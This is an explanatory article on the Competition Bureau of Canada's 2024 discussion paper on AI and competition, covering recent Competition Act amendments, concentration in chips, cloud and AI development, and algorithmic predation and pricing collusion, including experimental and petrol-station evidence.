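# The Competition Bureau of Canada's 2024 discussion paper "Artificial intelligence and competition"

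## What is the discussion paper, and what law lies behind it?

The Competition Bureau's *Artificial intelligence and competition* is a 27-page discussion paper on how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect competition in Canada. The Bureau published it on 20 March 2024 and took comments until 7 July. The paper covers both competition among the firms that make AI and how firms in any market might use AI to weaken rivals, collude or mislead buyers.

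The Competition Bureau is the independent agency that enforces the Competition Act, Canada's federal competition law. Its head is the Commissioner of Competition, who was Matthew Boswell when the discussion paper appeared. The Bureau investigates, but the Competition Tribunal rules on mergers and most other business conduct. The Bureau's *Changes to the Provisions on Mergers and Restrictive Trade Practices* (2024) explains that the Commissioner applies to the Tribunal, a body with expertise in economics, business and law, which can make orders that businesses must obey. The Bureau also advises governments on how their laws and regulations affect competition.

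An agency uses a discussion paper to set out issues on which it has not yet taken a position and to collect information from people who know the field. When the Competition Bureau (2024) launched this one, it asked to hear from businesses in AI markets and from AI experts. The paper is therefore neither a guideline on how the Bureau will enforce the law nor a finding about any firm. The Bureau states that the paper is "not meant to predict any outcomes or provide any recommendations", and the wording is mostly tentative, describing what firms "could" do and how markets "may" develop. The main text names no AI company. The part on public policy fits the disclaimer less well, because the Bureau tells policymakers there that their rules should be technology-neutral and make it easier for firms to enter and grow.

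The first of the paper's three sections deals with the definition of AI. The second describes the markets that produce it, in three stages that the Bureau calls infrastructure, development and deployment. The third covers possible harms to competition and ends with policy advice.

Many of the paper's facts come from abroad. Of its 64 notes, 18 cite a September 2023 report on foundation models by the Competition and Markets Authority, the Bureau's British counterpart. (A foundation model is trained on large amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks.) Seven notes cite a report on computing power from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, and another seven cite the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Two cite the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law. No note cites a study of a Canadian AI market.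 This is a small weakness for subjects such as chips or cloud computing, which the same few firms sell in many countries, but a larger one for anything that depends on local conditions, such as the data and capital available to a Canadian start-up.

### The law a reader needs

Competition law exists largely to keep market power in check. In the paper's glossary, the Competition Bureau defines market power as a firm's ability to influence the price of its product. In later guidance, from November 2024, the Bureau defines it more broadly as the ability to profitably influence some dimension of competition, such as price, quality, variety, service, advertising or innovation. The broader definition suits AI better because many people use chatbots without paying, and a supplier with weak rivals could let a free product get worse instead of charging for it.

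Market power lasts only if there are barriers to entry, meaning anything that makes it hard for new competitors to enter the market. Without them, a firm that raised its prices would attract new competitors and lose customers to them. The high cost of the chips and data centres needed to train a large model may be one such barrier, and much of the paper discusses barriers of this kind.

Firms have a horizontal relationship when they compete for the same customers, as two chatbot makers do. If they merge, customers lose a choice. A vertical relationship is one between a supplier and its customer, such as a cloud company that rents processing power to a chatbot maker. If those two merge, customers keep the same choices at first, but the risk is that the cloud company, now with its own chatbot, has a reason to overcharge or cut off the other chatbot makers that depend on it. A firm that works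 at more than one stage of production is vertically integrated.

The main legal test is whether a merger or practice substantially lessens or prevents competition. Section 92 of the Government of Canada's *Competition Act* (1985) applies this test to both completed and proposed mergers. A merger lessens competition when it removes existing rivalry, and prevents competition when it stops rivalry that would otherwise have developed, as when an established firm buys a start-up that was about to challenge it. In both cases, the Tribunal compares the market with the merger to what the market would be without it. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", and the Bureau does not base its assessment only on predicted prices.

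The Bureau groups the possible harms by its enforcement areas. The first, mergers and monopolistic practices, includes abuse of dominance, which is conduct by a firm with substantial market power that harms competition or is meant to. The second is cartels, in which competitors agree to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict supply. The agreement itself is a crime, so a prosecutor does not have to prove a substantial effect on competition. The third, deceptive marketing, covers false or misleading claims made to promote a product. Some forms, such as deceptive telemarketing, are also crimes.

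### A law in the middle of change

Parliament heavily amended the Competition Act in December 2023, three months before the paper came out, and again in June 2024, while the public was still commenting on the paper. The paper explains neither set of amendments.

| Change | In force from | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Market study powers; end of the efficiencies defence for mergers; new test and higher penalties for abuse of dominance | 15 December 2023 | Before the paper |
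| Presumption against mergers that raise concentration; tacit coordination as a factor in merger cases | 20 June 2024 | During the consultation |
| Review of harmful agreements between firms that do not compete; end of the efficiencies defence for agreements | 15 December 2024 | After the consultation |
| Wider rights for private parties to bring cases | 20 June 2025 | After the consultation |

The first set came in Bill C-56, the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Excise Tax Act and the Competition Act* (2023). It repealed the efficiencies defence, under which merging firms could keep an anti-competitive merger from being blocked by showing that its cost savings outweighed the harm. The defence would have mattered for AI because fixed costs there are very large, so two developers could have argued that pooling their computing saved more than their customers lost. The Bureau still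 looks at efficiencies, but only for signs that a merger would increase rivalry.

The same act loosened the test for abuse of dominance. Previously, the Commissioner had to prove that a firm was dominant, that it intended to harm a competitor or competition, and that competition had suffered substantially (Competition Bureau, 2023). Now dominance and either intent or effect are enough for an order to stop the conduct. The effect still does not count if it results from superior competitive performance, such as offering a better product. Financial penalties and stronger remedies, such as an order to sell assets, still require all three elements. The maximum penalty for a first violation rose from $10 million to $25 million, or three times the benefit the firm gained if that is more. If the benefit cannot reasonably be calculated, 3% of the firm's worldwide revenue is used instead of three times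 the benefit. For the largest technology companies, 3% of revenue would far exceed $25 million.

Bill C-56 also gave the Bureau new powers for market studies, which are in-depth examinations of a market that lead to advice rather than prosecution. Earlier studies relied on public information, information the Bureau already held and whatever firms chose to provide. Under the new section 10.1, the Commissioner can ask a court to order firms to supply information. The Commissioner must first consult the responsible minister, publish draft terms of reference for at least 15 days of public comment and get the minister's approval of the final terms. The study may then take up to 18 months, which the minister can extend. Prices and contracts for computing are often confidential, so the power to compel evidence could greatly affect what a study of AI finds.

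The June 2024 changes came in the Government of Canada's *Fall Economic Statement Implementation Act, 2023* (2024), or Bill C-59. The most important change for AI is the presumption that a merger harms competition if it raises concentration too far. Despite the year in the act's title, the presumption dates from 20 June 2024, when the version of section 92 that includes it in the Government of Canada's *Competition Act* (2024) begins. Bill C-56 contains no such rule.

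The presumption uses a concentration index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Five firms with 20% each give an index of 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of them merge, the shares become 40, 20, 20 and 20, and the index rises by 800 to 2,800. A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*. The presumption applies if the index rises by more than 100 and either the new index is above 1,800 or the merged firm has more than 30% of the market. The merging firms must then prove, on a balance of probabilities, that the merger will not harm competition substantially. Before the change, the Tribunal could not act on high concentration alone, and the Commissioner had to prove the harm with other evidence.

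A large firm can reach the threshold by buying a very small competitor. In one of the Bureau's examples, a firm with 30% of a market buys a competitor with 2%, which adds 120 points to the index. A firm with half the market could trigger the presumption by buying a rival with barely more than 1%. But the formula misses two kinds of deal that the Bureau raises concerns about in the paper. If market share is measured by sales, buying a start-up that has none adds nothing to the index. Nor does a purely vertical merger, such as a cloud company's purchase of a model developer in a market where the cloud company does not compete. In those cases the Commissioner still has to prove harm in the ordinary way. The 2024 act helps somewhat with small acquisitions by giving the Commissioner three years after completion to challenge a merger, instead of the usual one, if the parties neither notified the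 Bureau nor asked it for a clearance certificate.

The bill did not include the presumption when the government introduced it. The original text would only have repealed the rule that stopped the Tribunal from acting on concentration alone, and the Bureau urged Parliament to add a presumption as well (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2024). The House of Commons sent the bill to committee on 18 March 2024, two days before the discussion paper came out, and the committee returned it with amendments on 6 May (Parliament of Canada, *Fall Economic Statement Implementation Act, 2023*, 2023). *Navigating the New Norm* (Davies, 2024) found that parliamentarians had adopted most of the Commissioner's proposals. So anyone who answered the consultation in its last 17 days did so under a stricter merger law than the one in force when the Bureau published its questions. *2024 Year in Review* (Salzberger,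 Rahim and colleagues, 2025) records that the Bureau obtained its first merger remedy under the presumption before the end of 2024. The presumption remained unchanged in June 2026.

Bill C-59 also added a factor for the Tribunal to weigh in merger cases: the likelihood that a merger will lead to express or tacit coordination between competitors. Tacit coordination means firms reach jointly profitable prices without an agreement. In the paper, the Bureau links this risk to pricing software.

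Private parties later gained rights too. Since June 2022 they had been able to ask the Tribunal for permission to bring abuse of dominance cases, but only if the conduct affected the whole of their business (Fasken, *Bill C-59 Receives Royal Assent*, 2024). Since 20 June 2025 an effect on part of the business is enough, and the Tribunal can also allow a case because it is in the public interest. If the case succeeds, the Tribunal can now order the firm to pay up to the value of the benefit it gained, to be shared among the applicant and others affected. An AI developer that believes its cloud supplier has shut it out therefore no longer depends on the Bureau to act, and has a financial reason to bring the case itself.

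### Defining AI, and the fate of Bill C-27

In the paper's first section, the Bureau finds that AI has no agreed definition, partly because people do not agree on what human intelligence is, and it does not settle on one. Academics treat AI as a branch of computer science, industry treats it as a set of tools, and governments want a definition they can regulate with. The Bureau considers the governments' view essential for a working definition. It cites the example of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a proposed law in Bill C-27, which was then before Parliament.

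Under that act, an AI system would have been any technology that handles data about what people do and works at least "partly autonomously". The definition lists some methods, including neural networks and machine learning, but also allows any other technique. It is narrower about the system's output, which has to be content, a decision, a recommendation or a prediction. In its notes, the Bureau gives this definition alongside those of the OECD and the European Union. It dates the European wording to June 2023, but the link leads to the European Commission's original 2021 proposal.

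The Bureau lists eight technologies instead of adopting one of these definitions. They are machine learning, deep learning, natural language processing, computer vision, generative AI, discriminative AI (which sorts and classifies data), robotics and knowledge-based systems. The entries overlap, since deep learning is a kind of machine learning and generative AI draws on several of the others. The list is also very broad, because the Bureau later counts anything that uses one of these technologies as an AI product, including chatbots and older expert systems built from hand-written rules. This breadth is acceptable in competition law because a case depends on which products customers treat as substitutes, and nobody has to settle whether those products are AI. It would be unworkable for a regulator that had to decide who needs a licence.

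Bill C-27, which contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and two privacy measures, never became law. The government tabled it in June 2022 (Attard-Frost, *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, 2025). According to the law firm Gowling WLG, a House of Commons committee was still reviewing the bill clause by clause when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session and all its unfinished bills. To revive one, a government has to introduce it again and start from first reading (Blakes, *Digital Policy Issues Face Uncertain Future After Prorogation of Parliament*, 2025). The Bureau had quoted the bill's definition only as an illustration, so the loss of the bill did not affect the paper's analysis of competition.

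## How does the paper divide the making of an AI product, and where could a few firms gain control?

The Competition Bureau divides the making of an AI product into three stages. AI infrastructure is the supply of data and compute (processing power, memory and storage). AI development is the supply of models, algorithms and architectures (the structures through which data flows in a model). AI deployment is the supply of finished products and services to customers. At each stage after the first, a firm has to make its inputs or buy them from a supplier, which may also be a competitor.

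The Bureau compares a chatbot with a self-driving car. A chatbot maker gathers text and trains a large language model, which learns to predict the next piece of a text. A self-driving car maker gathers images, video and audio. It uses computer vision, which extracts information from images, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Both need compute, though their requirements differ. A company that controlled most of the world's text would therefore have little power over carmakers, but one that controlled AI chips could delay both products.

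The Bureau sorts its concerns by area of law. This reference groups them by stage instead, and some belong to more than one.

### Infrastructure: chips, cloud computing and data

Most developers train their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at the same time. A few companies design these chips and a few others manufacture them, at costs the Bureau describes as high and steeply rising. A developer without its own data centre will probably rent computing power over the internet from a cloud company, and a few large firms dominate that business too. High costs could keep out new suppliers of computing power as well as new developers, who may have to rent from a company that makes competing models. A shortage of GPUs in early 2024 added to these difficulties.

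Chip design appears to have become less concentrated since then. *Chipping In* (Schwanen, 2026), a commentary for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI accelerators at almost 90% in 2024. *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives it about 70% of AI chips. The two figures may not measure the same market, but a fall in Nvidia's share would fit the growing use of chips that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. Manufacturing is still concentrated, as one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes chips for Nvidia and all four of these firms.

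A developer that leaves Nvidia may also become more dependent on its cloud supplier. According to the US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), customers could at the time use the chips designed by Amazon, Google and Microsoft only through those companies' own clouds. A developer that switches also has to rewrite part of its software, because Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's chips.

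Evidence of concentration in the cloud market depends on the measure. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 63% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61% two years earlier. Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) puts their shares at 26%, 19% and 16% in the third quarter of 2026, or 61% in total. But new firms have entered the market. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* records that CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, grew from almost nothing to become one of the ten largest cloud providers in two years. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, joined the top ten in 2026.

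These figures cover all cloud services. For AI chips alone, the research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In a related estimate, Epoch AI found that Google held the most, largely because of the chips it designs itself. The data do not cover every owner, but ownership is the better guide to who could withhold compute, since the owner decides whether to rent it out.

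Spending figures from 2024 support the Bureau's concern about high upfront costs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected that to approach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in a single quarter of 2024, nearly all of it for cloud computing and AI. Anthropic and OpenAI covered their upfront costs with help from cloud companies, which FTC staff found to be by far their largest source of money and compute. A start-up without such a backer would find it much harder to keep up.

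The Bureau is less certain about data. Developers took most of the training data for recent well-known models from public sources, which suggests that a new firm could find most of what it needs. But developers often use proprietary data for alignment, which means making a model's output match what its users want. Some research also suggests that developers could run out of public text within a few years. Large technology companies would then have an advantage, because they hold data from their other businesses.

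That advantage could weaken if better training methods achieve the same results with less data, or if developers use synthetic (computer-generated) data. The Bureau warns that synthetic data can lead to model collapse, in which a model's output becomes more repetitive and less accurate. Schwanen doubts that proprietary data gives any firm an insurmountable lead, since every competitive foundation model also relies on public or licensed material and developers now compete to get more from smaller, better datasets. Much of the data useful for alignment comes from people who rank a model's answers, and developers often hire contractors to organise this work. A new firm can also pay for it, so the barrier to getting this data is largely its cost.

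FTC staff instead place data in the development stage. Their four layers are chips, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. This placement suits data that a developer gathers and cleans itself, while the Bureau's suits data that a developer has to license from an outside owner. The Bureau could not say to what extent a market for such licensed data existed.

### Development: scale, feedback and open models

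Large technology companies, start-ups and academic groups all develop AI. The Bureau's main concern at this stage is economies of scale, which arise because a developer pays for training once, however many customers it serves. In a hypothetical example, a model that takes $1 billion to train has a training cost of $1,000 per customer with a million customers, but $10 with 100 million. There may also be economies of scope, because a developer can adapt one foundation model for many products. The market could then end up with a few firms that offer many of those products.

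The Bureau also expects two kinds of network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable as its use grows. An indirect network effect arises if a model gains value as more applications use it. A data network effect arises when a developer uses data from its users to improve a model, and the better model attracts more users, who then generate more data. The Bureau adds in a note that AI seems no more prone than other digital markets to direct network effects, where the number of users itself makes a product more valuable.

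The data loop protects an established developer only if its users' data improve the model more than a competitor could by other means, such as paid reviewers or better methods. The Bureau cites research that links AI to such loops, but it cites no measurement of how large a lead they give.

Open models are the main limit on a few firms' control. The Bureau describes a closed-source model as one whose owner keeps the code private, and an open-source model as one whose code anyone can view, change and share. This distinction is too simple for AI models, which can be open to different degrees. FTC staff use "open-weights" for models whose developers let anyone download the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the output. The developer may still keep the training data secret or restrict use through a licence. A company with the weights can run and adapt the model without sending its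 data to the developer, but may not be able to rebuild the model.

Schwanen considers open models an important force for competition. His example is Meta's, which can serve as an alternative to the large commercial models. He also quotes a White House plan on the value of open models to start-ups, which can use them without depending on a closed developer. But in January 2025, none of the flagship models of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI had open weights. A company that uses an open model still needs chips to run it, so open weights do little to reduce concentration in infrastructure.

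The number of models is a poor measure of competition. Schwanen cites a database of more than 3,200 AI models as a sign of a lively market, but only slightly more than 40 of those released since the end of 2020 count as frontier models, the most advanced of their time. Most of these frontier models came from companies with very large financial or technical backing. Users therefore have far more choice among models for narrow tasks than among the best general models.

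### Deployment: building or buying a model

A firm that sells an AI product can develop its own model or buy access to one. Many buy access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model on another company's computers. This makes entry much cheaper because a small firm does not have to train a model, but it also leaves the firm exposed if its supplier raises the price or releases a competing product.

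At this stage the Bureau is concerned that large firms could use their strength in one market to win another. They could do this by tying, which means supplying one product only to customers who also take a second, or by bundling, which means selling the two together. If a dominant maker of office software added its own chatbot at no extra charge, an independent chatbot maker would have to compete with a price of zero. A platform could also favour its own products, for instance by placing them first in its recommendations, a related practice called self-preferencing.

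The Bureau accepts that tying and bundling are common and can reduce costs, so they are only sometimes abuses. Microsoft has put language models into its office programs and Google has put AI answers into its search results, and many users may find both convenient. To show harm, an agency would need evidence that rivals lost customers because of the bundle and not because their products were worse.

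The Bureau says product differentiation can either harm or help competition. A firm that uses AI to make its product distinctive may face less pressure on price and gain market power. But distinctive products also make it harder for competitors to coordinate, and new inventions may soon erode the firm's advantage.

### How an integrated supplier could exclude a rival

A cloud company that sells its own chatbot also supplies some of the firms it competes with. It could refuse to rent them compute, or it could use a margin squeeze, leaving too small a gap between what it charges them for compute and what it charges the public for its chatbot. The Bureau mentions both practices without working through them. The figures below are invented and are per customer.

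| | Integrated supplier | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 40 | 70 |
| Other costs | 20 | 20 |
| Total cost | 60 | 90 |
| Price of the chatbot | 85 | 85 |
| Profit or loss | 25 | −5 |

The rival's chatbot business has other costs of 20, the same as the supplier's, but the gap between 85 and 70 leaves it only 15 to cover them. The supplier's own chatbot business would also lose 5 per customer if it had to pay 70 for compute. Yet the supplier sells well above its total cost of 60, so a test only for below-cost prices would miss the problem.

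The squeeze also costs the supplier money. It earns 30 on the compute it sells for 70 when the rival wins a customer, but only 25 when its own chatbot does, so it gives up 5 on every customer it takes from the rival. It would normally accept this only if it hoped to gain later. If the rival left the market and the supplier then raised its chatbot's price above 90, it would earn more per customer than it had by selling compute.

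The rival could stay if another cloud company rented it compute for 65, since it would then break even at a chatbot price of 85. But switching may be slow. In July 2019 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, and FTC staff found signs in its public code that the move was still under way 17 months later. Other cloud companies may also lack spare capacity. In 2023 one wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of GPU time. During such a shortage, a refusal to supply does more damage than the number of cloud companies would suggest.

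### Partnerships between cloud companies and developers

A cloud company can gain influence over a developer without buying it. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships. According to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. In return, the cloud companies received shares or rights to part of the profits. The developers also promised to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services, which FTC staff call "circular spending."

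Under other terms, at least one developer effectively could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. Some cloud companies could also see confidential technical and business information about developers whose models competed with their own.

FTC staff suggested that a cloud company with a stake in one developer might limit the compute it offers to others, and that exclusive terms might deprive competing cloud companies of large customers. The staff did not find that either had happened, and their study did not assess the effect on competition. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted to publish the study but objected to its section on possible harms. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he called that section speculation and argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support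 broad conclusions. His objection is fair for the forecasts, but it does not apply to the contract terms, which the staff took partly from the companies' internal documents.

Later events suggest that the best-funded developers were not locked in. Schwanen points to OpenAI's growing list of partners besides Microsoft, and notes that authorities in the United States, Britain and Germany looked into such partnerships and decided not to act. Anthropic now ranks as a cloud supplier itself. These examples are little evidence of the position of small developers, which have much less to bargain with.

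### Mergers and the purchase of young rivals

The Bureau's concern about a merger depends on how the two firms are related. If they are competitors (a horizontal merger), it would look beyond their combined market share, because exclusive data or network effects may give a firm more power than its market share indicates.

In a vertical merger, the Bureau would ask whether the merged firm has both the ability and the incentive to cut off competitors. In the invented example, the supplier has the ability if its rival cannot find compute elsewhere. Its incentive is the profit its own chatbot would make from customers who leave the rival.

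A conglomerate merger joins firms in related markets, and the main worry is tying. If a maker of office software bought a chatbot company, it could offer the two products only as a package. The Bureau also suggests extra scrutiny of any type of merger involving a supplier of AI chips or cloud services, because those markets are already concentrated.

The last concern is that a large firm may buy a young company to keep it from becoming a rival. Many such purchases are small. An earlier FTC study counted 616 deals that five large technology companies made between 2010 and 2019 and had not reported under the American merger notification rules. Of these, 65% were worth between $1 million and $25 million.

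Some firms also get much of what buying a start-up would give them without buying it. The large company reportedly hires the start-up's experts and pays to license its technology, and the start-up remains a separate company. On 19 March 2024, the day before the Bureau published its paper, Microsoft announced that the chief executive of the start-up Inflection would lead Microsoft's AI business. FTC staff put Microsoft's deal with Inflection in the same group as Amazon's with Adept and Google's with Character.AI, both from later in 2024. Britain's competition authority reviewed the Inflection deal as a merger and closed the case.

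Merger rules based on market shares can also fail to cover an important deal. If Amazon bought Anthropic, combining their shares of cloud services, which are 26% and 2% on Haranas's figures, would add 104 points to the concentration index. But the index would reach only about 1,460, and the merged firm would have 28% of the market. The Canadian presumption against concentrating mergers would not apply in that market, even though a leading cloud company would own one of the leading AI developers.

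### Are the three stages markets?

Schwanen argues that AI changes too quickly for an agency to rely on fixed market boundaries. He cites the FTC's case against Meta, which did not mention TikTok when it began in 2020. TikTok had become a formidable competitor by the time a judge rejected the claim that Meta held a monopoly. Schwanen wants the Bureau to look at "innovation markets", where firms compete through research, talent and intellectual property. He also wants the Bureau to judge each case by its effects, ask small developers what holds them back and check whether good open models are available. He accepts that it should act if a firm controls an essential input, but he prefers commitments to share access over breaking up the firm.

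The evidence supports him that the boundaries are unstable. Anthropic has moved from development into infrastructure, and the large cloud companies now design chips. But a firm that works at several stages could also squeeze a rival, so unstable boundaries do not show that market power is weak. The comparison with Meta is also imperfect, because TikTok did not have to buy its main input from Meta, whereas a new chatbot maker may have to rent compute from a company with its own chatbot.

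The Bureau's division is also less rigid than the one Schwanen warns against. Each stage contains several markets, and the Bureau does not propose to measure any firm's share of "AI development" as a whole. The stages show which firms depend on which others, which an investigator has to know before looking for a refusal to supply or a margin squeeze. Schwanen uses the same three stages to organise his commentary.

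The paper's divisions are too broad to determine whether a firm is dominant, particularly in infrastructure, where chips, cloud services and data have different suppliers. Nvidia's share of about 70% of AI chips could support a claim of dominance. Amazon's 26% of cloud spending would be weak support, so a case against a cloud company would probably need to define a narrower market, such as GPUs that a start-up can rent at short notice to train a model.

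## How could firms use AI to harm competition or mislead buyers in any market?

The Competition Bureau's concerns extend well beyond the firms that make AI, because an airline or a landlord that has never built an AI model can still use one to set prices or write advertisements.

### Targeted predation

Predatory pricing means selling at a loss to drive out a competitor and gain market power. It is normally expensive because a large firm loses money on all its existing customers. The Competition Bureau suggests that AI could make it cheaper by predicting which customers are likely to leave, so the firm can cut its price below cost only for them.

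The following figures are invented. A firm has 1,000 customers who each buy one unit for 12. Each unit costs the firm 10, so it makes a profit of 2,000. A new rival then makes an offer that would attract 100 of the customers.

| Response | Calculation | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the price at 12 and lose the 100 | 900 × 2 | 1,800 |
| Cut the price to 9 for everyone | 1,000 × −1 | −1,000 |
| Cut the price to 9 for the 100 only | 900 × 2 − 100 × 1 | 1,700 |

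The general cut costs the firm 2,800 more than letting the 100 customers go, while the targeted cut costs it only 100 more. The rival has to beat a price of 9 either way. The targeted cut is also harder to detect, because the firm's average price is still 11.70, well above its unit cost.

The example assumes that the algorithm makes no mistakes. If the firm had to offer the discount to 200 customers to reach the right 100, its profit would fall to 1,400. Customers might also learn to threaten to leave, and the rival might have enough money to survive.

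The example also leaves out how the firm recovers its losses, and predation makes no sense unless it does. The Competition Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a submission to the OECD that covers the Bureau's separate consultation on algorithmic pricing, suggests that the firm could raise prices for customers who are less sensitive to price. In the example, charging each of the other 900 customers 0.34 more would bring profit back to about 2,000. But if those customers would have paid 12.34 all along, the firm could have charged them that without predation. The increase is a reward for predation only if the rival's departure makes it possible.

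Targeted discounts can also be ordinary competition. The Bureau accepts that a small firm could use the same software to win customers from a large one. The Bureau's notes on algorithmic predation cite a law journal article and an OECD paper, but no actual case.

### Cartels and shared software

In an explicit cartel, people at competing firms make the agreement and AI helps them carry it out. Software can apply the agreed prices, monitor other members' prices and respond when one cheats.

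Software that reacts quickly to price cuts can help hold a cartel together, because a member that undercuts the others gains only until they react. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a member earns 50 a week at the cartel price, 100 a week while it undercuts the others and 20 a week in the price war that follows. If the others take four weeks to react, the member gains 200 by cheating, and it takes almost seven weeks of price war to wipe out that gain. If their software reacts within a day, the member gains about 7, and less than two days of price war wipe it out. The agreement is a crime whatever tools the members use, so such a case requires no new legal theory.

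In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, competitors coordinate through a shared supplier (the hub) rather than directly. A supplier of pricing software could act as the hub by collecting private data from competing firms and recommending prices that raise their joint profit. The Bureau's 2021 guidelines applied when the discussion paper appeared. According to Mondaq's *Competition Bureau Publishes New Competitor Collaboration Guidelines*, they listed an agreement to use a common pricing algorithm as possible price-fixing. The Bureau would still need evidence of an agreement or understanding to control prices, so two competitors do not break the law just by buying the same program.

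The Bureau later investigated RealPage and Yardi, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Bureau looked at three kinds of conduct: pooling landlords' private data, using rules that could inflate the recommended rents, and discouraging landlords from rejecting the recommendations. The Competition Bureau (2025) closed the investigation on 10 November 2025 because landlords had not used the software widely enough to harm competition substantially. That finding does not settle whether the same conduct would be legal in a market where most landlords used the software. In the United States, the Justice Department sued RealPage and several landlords in August 2024 over alleged price-fixing, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

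### Collusion without an agreement

Pricing algorithms could also collude tacitly, without a cartel or a hub. Two firms could each install their own pricing software, instruct it only to maximise profit, and end up with high prices because both programs learn that undercutting is unprofitable. Although the firms would have made no agreement, buyers would be no better off than under a cartel.

The two main Canadian provisions on collusion both require an agreement. Section 45 of the Competition Act covers cartels, and section 90.1 lets the Competition Tribunal prohibit other agreements that substantially harm competition. Firms engage in "conscious parallelism" when they set similar prices independently, each aware of how the others are likely to react. Mondaq's *Competition Bureau Updates Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* reports that the 2021 guidelines did not treat this as an agreement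 under section 45. Davies' *Canadian Competition Bureau publishes draft guidelines* notes that the Bureau now expressly requires a "meeting of the minds" for section 90.1 as well. Fasken (2025) adds that the agreement can be informal or even tacit, but that conscious parallelism alone is not enough.

The Competition Bureau (2026) keeps this position in draft cartel guidelines that it published on 15 July 2026 and applies until it issues a final version. But the guidelines also list facts that could help prove an agreement when firms' prices move together. According to Fasken's *Competition Bureau proposes new cartel enforcement guidelines* (2026), these include shared algorithms and practices that let competitors monitor each other's prices. The Bureau would therefore have a better chance against firms that share software than against firms whose separate programs learn the same strategy.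 Merger law can take tacit coordination into account without an agreement, but only when firms merge.

### Has tacit algorithmic collusion happened?

In the discussion paper, the Competition Bureau writes that tacit algorithmic collusion "has not yet been observed or proven explicitly in real-world markets", though it has appeared in experiments. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market with two firms that sold similar products. Each firm let a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error, set its price.

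The program keeps a table of values, *Q*(*s*, *a*), that estimate the long-run profit from charging price *a* in situation *s*. The situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period the program updates the entry it has just used:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × (profit + *δ* × highest *Q* in the next situation)

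Here *α* is the speed of learning and *δ* is the weight on future profit (0.95 in the main tests). The next situation includes the price the program just charged, so the table can come to reflect that a price cut now leads to lower profits later. The program starts by choosing prices at random and gradually switches to those with the highest values.

Calvano and colleagues measured collusion as the share of the possible extra profit that the firms obtained:

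*Δ* = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what the firms earn when neither could gain by changing only its own price in a single round. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, and the average *Δ* was between 70% and 90% across the learning settings. If one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high ones. When the researchers reduced *δ* to 0.35, *Δ* fell to 16%. This suggests that the high prices depended on the threat of future losses and did not simply result from poor learning.

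But the programs learned slowly. At a middle setting, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle on a stable strategy, which is about 590 days if prices change every minute and more than 2,300 years if they change once a day. Prices began to rise much earlier, however. The result also depends on the algorithm and the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested other learning algorithms in a market where two firms sell identical products and the cheaper one wins every customer. After 10 million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings of six such algorithms ended near the competitive price.

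The main evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations, which must report price changes to a public authority in real time. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied these stations after AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They could not see which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to competitors. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote that study, explain in an article of the same name that a station counted as a user if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test.

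Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that head offices help their stations install new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) by about 15%. Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40%.

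Better demand forecasting does not easily explain this pattern, because it should also have helped stations without competitors. In an earlier version of the study with somewhat different estimates, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing, which fits a slow learning process. The stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase.

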